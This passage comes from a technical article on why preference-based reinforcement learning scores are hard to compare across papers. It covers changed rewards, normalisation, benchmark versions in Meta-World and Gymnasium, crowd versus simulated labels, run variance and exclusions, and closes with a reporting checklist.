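Nobody can check whether the alive bonus is equivalent to the original penalty, or convert scores between the two papers, without knowing the size of that penalty.

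Lindner and colleagues also failed to match the results of a second paper, by Wilde and colleagues (2020). The method did worse in Lindner and colleagues' tests than in the original paper. Its code wasn't public either, so they couldn't find the cause. They could still compare methods by running them all in their own set-up, but they couldn't tell how their scores related to the published ones.

### Normalised scores

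Normalising can make two scores comparable when the tasks differ only in the scale or zero point of the return. Cliff Walking is a useful test because it is easy to calculate how Brown and colleagues' changes affect the return. An agent that reaches the goal at step n after f falls has a return of −n − 99f under the original reward and 1,250 − 6n − 99f under theirs. Their method, LEOPARD, averaged 670 with comparisons and good demonstrations.

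If none of the runs included a fall, the average arrival was at step (1,250 − 670) / 6, or about 97, and the original return would have been about −97. B-Pref's normalised return divides this by the return of an agent trained on the true reward. Suppose that agent takes the shortest safe route, which earns 1,172 under the new reward and −13 under the original:

new reward: 670 / 1,172 ≈ 0.57

original reward: −97 / −13 ≈ 7.4

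The behaviour is identical, but a score above 1 means better than the reference agent on the first scale and worse on the second. Lindner and colleagues found the same problem in Wilde and colleagues' method, which used a ratio of returns. They pointed out that a ratio is meaningful only if all rewards are positive, and used a difference instead.

B-Pref's walking tasks never give a negative reward, so a higher ratio there means the agent earned more reward. The size of the ratio still depends on where the reward scale puts zero. An agent that earns 700 against a reference of 900 gets 0.78, but if both earn an extra 1,000 points for staying upright, the ratio becomes 1,700 / 1,900, or 0.89.

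For their own results, Lindner and colleagues used two reference policies, as DERAIL does. They subtracted a random policy's return from the agent's return and from an expert's, then divided the agent's difference by the expert's.

In Cliff Walking, a convenient lower reference is a policy that wanders for all 250 steps without falling or arriving, because it earns −250 under both rewards. With the shortest safe route as the expert, LEOPARD's score becomes

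new reward: (670 + 250) / (1,172 + 250) ≈ 0.65

original reward: (−97 + 250) / (−13 + 250) ≈ 0.65.

The two results agree because, without falls, the new return is always 1,250 plus 6 times the original return. The subtraction removes the 1,250 and the division removes the 6. This also works for any other change that multiplies all returns by a positive number and adds a constant, as long as both papers use the same two reference policies.

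The agreement no longer holds when runs include falls. The next table shows three kinds of behaviour that would all average 670 under the new reward, assuming every run reaches the goal.

| Average falls | Average arrival (step) | Original return | Rescaled, new reward | Rescaled, original reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 97 | −97 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 80 | −179 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 64 | −262 | 0.65 | −0.05 |

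If the agent falls twice, it scores lower under the original reward than an agent that never arrives. Rescaling can't reveal this, because a single score doesn't show how much of the loss came from delay and how much from falls. A reader who also knew the average number of falls could calculate the original return exactly.

Rescaling also doesn't remove the earlier reversal, in which the agent that falls once scores higher than the slow, careful agent under the new reward but lower under the original.

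The rescaled scores also depend on the choice of lower reference. A random policy would fall often in Cliff Walking, so using it as the lower reference would make the two rescaled scores differ even for agents that never fall.

### When the task changes under the same name

Brown and colleagues described their changes in their paper. Readers are more likely to miss changes that a library's developers make to a task without renaming it.

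The reward functions in Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks, have changed. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Meta-World+* how the developers wrote one reward function and adapted it to the other tasks by removing the steps each task didn't need. The developers later replaced these rewards, now called V1, with a new set called V2. In the pick-place task, where the arm carries an object to a target, the V1 reward peaks at around 1,200 points per step and the V2 reward at 10.

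Some researchers noticed that Meta-World's rewards had changed. For example, *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) attributes the difference between its baseline scores and those in the original Meta-World paper to the new rewards, and identifies the exact version of the code it used. Other papers compared results across the two reward sets as if they came from the same test.

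McLean and colleagues measured the effect in multi-task reinforcement learning, in which one agent learns many tasks and receives the true reward. They ran each method ten times with each set of rewards. The table gives success rates (%) on a set of 10 tasks. The published scores are from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE.

| Method | Published | V1 rewards | V2 rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
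| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

Soft Modularization's published score came from the V1 rewards, while PaCo's and MOORE's came from V2. Among the published scores, Soft Modularization ranks last, almost 14 points behind PaCo. When all three methods use the same rewards, it ranks first, although its lead over MOORE on V2 is too small to mean much.

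The V1 column needs some caution because McLean and colleagues took each method's settings from its own paper, so PaCo and MOORE ran on V1 with settings chosen for V2. This may explain part of PaCo's fall to 26.2. On a larger set of 50 tasks, switching from V1 to V2 raised Soft Modularization from 60.6 to 65.8 and PaCo from 18.6 to 58.4. MOORE rose from 61.2 to 65.3, but another table in the same paper gives its V2 score as 72.0, so it is unclear which method leads on V2.

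McLean and colleagues could not reproduce the published results for a fourth method, PCGrad. The original paper reported success rates of 90% on 10 tasks and 70% on 50, but they got 70.5% and 45.8%. They think the original results came from an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available.

None of these methods learns from preferences, but a change of reward could affect a preference experiment more because it also affects the labels. With rewards of up to 1,200 points per step, a noisy teacher such as B-Pref's Stoc would almost never make a mistake. V1 rewards can also depend on earlier events, such as whether the gripper has already closed, and a reward model that sees only the current state and action can't learn this. Preference papers usually report success rates on Meta-World tasks, which are on the same scale for V1 and V2, so a table of results wouldn't show that two papers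 had used different rewards.

The new release by McLean and colleagues lets users choose either set of rewards, so researchers can repeat old experiments as well as new ones.

### Version numbers in Gymnasium

Gymnasium puts a version number in the name of each task, such as Walker2d-v4, so readers can easily spot a mismatch if papers print the number. According to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page, versions 2 and 3 give identical training results with default settings. Version 4 moved to a newer simulator, and its results are comparable with earlier ones except for Ant and the humanoid robots. Between versions 4 and 5, the page describes results as different in general but unchanged for HalfCheetah. It lists Swimmer's results as identical in one place and only close in another.

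One change in version 5 corrects the alive bonus, which robots had received even on unhealthy steps. When episodes are set to end once the robot becomes unhealthy, each has at most one unhealthy step, its last, so the correction lowers the return by only 1 point per fall. Even so, the Farama Foundation's announcement, *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, credits the correction with faster learning.

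Walker2d's body changed as well. Through version 4, its left foot had a friction of 1.9 and its right foot 0.9. Both now have 1.9, so the right foot slides less and needs more force to move, according to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page. Nobody can correct an old score for this, because the same actions now produce different movements.

In Ant, version 5 always subtracts a penalty for contact forces, which version 4 left out by default. According to the Farama Foundation's *Ant* page, the penalty is 0.0005 times the sum of the squares of 78 force values, each limited to between −1 and 1, so it can't exceed 0.039 per step, or 39 points per episode. Version 5 also includes these forces in the agent's observations by default, which increases its input from 27 numbers to 105. This could affect a preference learner more than the penalty does, because a reward model has to learn which inputs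 matter from a limited number of comparisons.

These pages describe the changes but not how much they affected scores. A reader can safely compare HalfCheetah results from versions 4 and 5, but has no basis for adjusting an old Walker2d or Ant score.

Two papers could both name Ant-v2 and still use different rewards. A user reported on GitHub, in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, that the contact forces in these versions of Ant were always zero with MuJoCo 2.0 but not with earlier releases of the simulator. Earlier, version 1 raised the horizon of the robot tasks to 1,000 steps, so scores from version 0 may come from shorter episodes.

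Small tasks change too. In Taxi, the agent drives passengers around a grid world. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* for April 2026 announce a fourth version of the task because its rainy setting had not worked as documented.

### Simulated labels and crowd labels

Two papers can use the same version of a task and still differ in who answers the comparisons. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this difference in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, using three Control Suite tasks that share a robot: Walker-stand, Walker-walk and Walker-run. For each task, they trained one agent on the true reward, one on labels from a perfectly reliable simulated teacher and one on labels from a crowd.

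Both preference learners received 1,000 labelled pairs in ten rounds, the last at step 190,000 of 500,000. In each round, the researchers asked 50 members of the crowd about each of 200 pairs. They used the majority answer as the label, discarded pairs for which it was "cannot tell", and sampled 100 of the rest for training. More than 2,000 people gave about 280,000 answers in total.

The score is the same ratio as B-Pref's normalised return, averaged over all training steps in the period. The table shows means of ten runs.

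| Training steps | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 190,000 | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0 to 190,000 | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Until the last round of feedback, the two kinds of label worked about equally well. After it, the agents trained with simulated labels did better, especially on Walker-stand. An experiment that ended at 190,000 steps would have shown practically no difference between the two kinds of label.

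Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to guide the robot once its behaviour is close to the goal. But the 50 people agreed with one another more in later rounds, which complicates this explanation. The agents may also have exploited mistakes in the reward model after the last round, when no new labels could correct them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

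Early in training, crowd labels led to higher returns than simulated labels. After the first round, which used the same clips for every task and both kinds of label, the normalised returns were 0.66 with crowd labels and 0.54 with simulated labels on Walker-stand, 0.87 and 0.69 on Walker-walk, and 1.01 and 0.96 on Walker-run. The researchers attribute the difference to ties, because the crowd often judged two clumsy clips to be equally good, while the simulated teacher always picked one.

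The share of matching labels was a poor predictor of the difference in performance. In the first round, the crowd and the simulated teacher gave the same label for 75% of pairs on Walker-walk but only 58% on Walker-run, where the agents' scores were closest. Selecting the pairs on which people agreed most didn't help. On Walker-walk, the normalised return was 0.56 with those pairs and 0.87 with pairs chosen at random.

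The crowd's final agent on Walker-walk ran instead of walking, at times with both feet off the ground. The task's reward has no penalty for going too fast, so a score based on it can't show whether the agent learned to walk.

The study shows that the source of the labels can change a score by as much as many new methods do. On Walker-stand, the same method had a late score of 0.61 with crowd labels and 0.96 with simulated labels, so a method that scores lower with crowd labels isn't necessarily worse than one that scores higher with simulated labels. Because the study used only one learning method, it can't show whether a ranking of methods under simulated labels would hold with people.

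### Feedback budgets and segment lengths

Studies with the same feedback budget can also differ in how many answers each label represents. Metcalf and colleagues trained on 1,000 labels per task, but each crowd label summarised 50 answers. A study in which one person answers 1,000 questions has the same nominal budget but far noisier labels.

Segment length affects both how much behaviour a teacher sees and how accurate its answers are. With 500 comparisons, B-Pref's teacher sees 50,000 steps when segments last 50 steps and 25,000 when they last 25. Longer segments also make some simulated teachers more reliable. Brown and colleagues' teacher, for example, answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula. If one HalfCheetah earns 0.1 points more per step than another, their totals differ by 1.6 over 16 steps and 3.2 over 32. The teacher picks the better one 83% of the time with the shorter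 segments and 96% with the longer ones. Two papers that both allow 500 comparisons from this teacher could therefore give their methods labels of quite different quality if their segments differ in length.

### Seeds and excluded runs

Scores also vary between runs of the same method. PEBBLE's normalised returns had standard deviations of up to about 0.2 on B-Pref's tasks. If two methods both vary this much, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

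0.2 × √(2 / number of runs),

or 0.16 with three runs each, 0.09 with ten and 0.07 with sixteen. As a rough rule, a difference of less than twice the standard error could easily be chance. With ten runs per method, this means a difference of less than about 0.18.

What changes from run to run also matters. Metcalf and colleagues drew different samples from the same crowd labels, so their ten runs don't show how much the result would vary with a different crowd.

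Researchers sometimes leave extreme runs out of an average. Brown and colleagues excluded Cliff Walking runs that scored below −3,000. An agent that never reaches the goal has to fall at least 28 times in 250 steps to score that low. The worst possible agent, which steps off the cliff at every step, would score −25,000. There is a good reason to exclude such a run, since it could largely determine the average by itself.

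The exclusion can still change a ranking. Suppose that 15 of the 16 runs in a setting average 670 and the last one scores −3,022 because it falls 28 times without arriving. Including it would lower the average to about 439, below the 580 that LEOPARD scored with good demonstrations alone. A cut-off for low scores removes only failures, so it helps the methods that fail most often. B-Pref's interquartile mean is fairer because it drops as many good runs as bad ones. With 16 runs, it drops four from each end, so a method that failed five times would still have one failure in its average.

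### What a comparison can support

The table sets out what a reader can conclude from two results, depending on what they have in common.

| What the results share | What a reader can conclude | What can still mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same paper and test conditions | Which method did better on that task, with that teacher and budget | Uneven tuning, too few runs, excluded runs |
| Different papers, but the same code, version, teacher, budget and score | Which method did better, if the gap is large | Different tuning, computers or simulator releases |
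| Only the name of the task | How each method did against the rivals in its own paper, but not which of the two is better | Everything in the rows above, as well as different rewards, horizons and robots |
| The same task with a changed reward | Which agent did better, if one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant | Any change that affects some behaviour more than other behaviour, such as the reward for waiting at the goal |

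The third row can apply even when two papers both name "Hopper" as their environment. Voelcker and colleagues found that SAC solved Gym's Hopper but struggled with the Control Suite's version, so readers can't tell how difficult a paper's test was if it names only "Hopper".

If a paper changed a benchmark's reward, researchers can re-evaluate its trained agents under the original reward. This puts the scores on the same scale, but it doesn't show how well the method would have done if trained on the original reward.

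McLean and colleagues advise researchers to run older methods themselves instead of copying published scores. This avoids mismatched versions, but researchers may put less effort into tuning a rival's method than their own. Reproducing a published score first is a useful check. McLean and colleagues got 71.4% for Soft Modularization with V1 rewards, against the published 71.8%, which suggests that their implementation was sound. They could not match PCGrad's published results, which is a reason not to compare its new scores with the published ones.

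Most of these problems are cheap to prevent. A paper on preference learning should report:

- the library, the full name of each task with its version number, and the release of the simulator;
- the horizon, whether episodes can end early, and what the agent earns after a failure or a success if the episode continues;
- every change to the reward, with exact numbers, and whether the same reward produces the labels and the scores;
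- what the policy and the reward model each observe, including the robot's position and the remaining time;
- how the simulated teacher handles mistakes and ties, or how many people answered each comparison and what instructions they had;
- the length of the segments in steps, the number of comparisons and when in training the teacher answered them;
- unscaled returns for the method and for every reference policy, along with the average episode length and number of failures;
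- how the researchers chose the settings for each method, and on which tasks;
- the number of runs, how much they varied, the rule for excluding any, how many it removed and the average with them included;
- the code and, where possible, the trained agents, so that others can score them under a different reward.
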